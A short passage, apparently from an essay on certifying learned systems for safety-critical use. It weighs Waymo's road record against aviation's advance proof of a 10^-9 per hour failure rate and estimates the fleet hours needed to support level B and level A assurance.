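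The argument that the rules block safer systems is therefore stronger for aids that leave every existing safeguard in place than for systems that remove one. Waymo's record suggests that a learned driver can injure far fewer people than human drivers do, and an aviation-style requirement to prove a catastrophic failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour in advance would have kept its cars off the road. But Waymo collected that evidence by exposing people on public streets to the risk of failure.

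Aviation's gradual approach is meant to collect experience where errors matter less. A fleet of 10,000 small aircraft, each flying 300 hours a year with an advisory detector, would accumulate 30 million hours in ten years. If the network stayed unchanged and investigators could identify every dangerous miss, ten years without one would be enough to support a level B failure rate. Supporting a level A rate would take the same fleet a thousand years, so a network in a level A role would still need a guard that engineers can verify.
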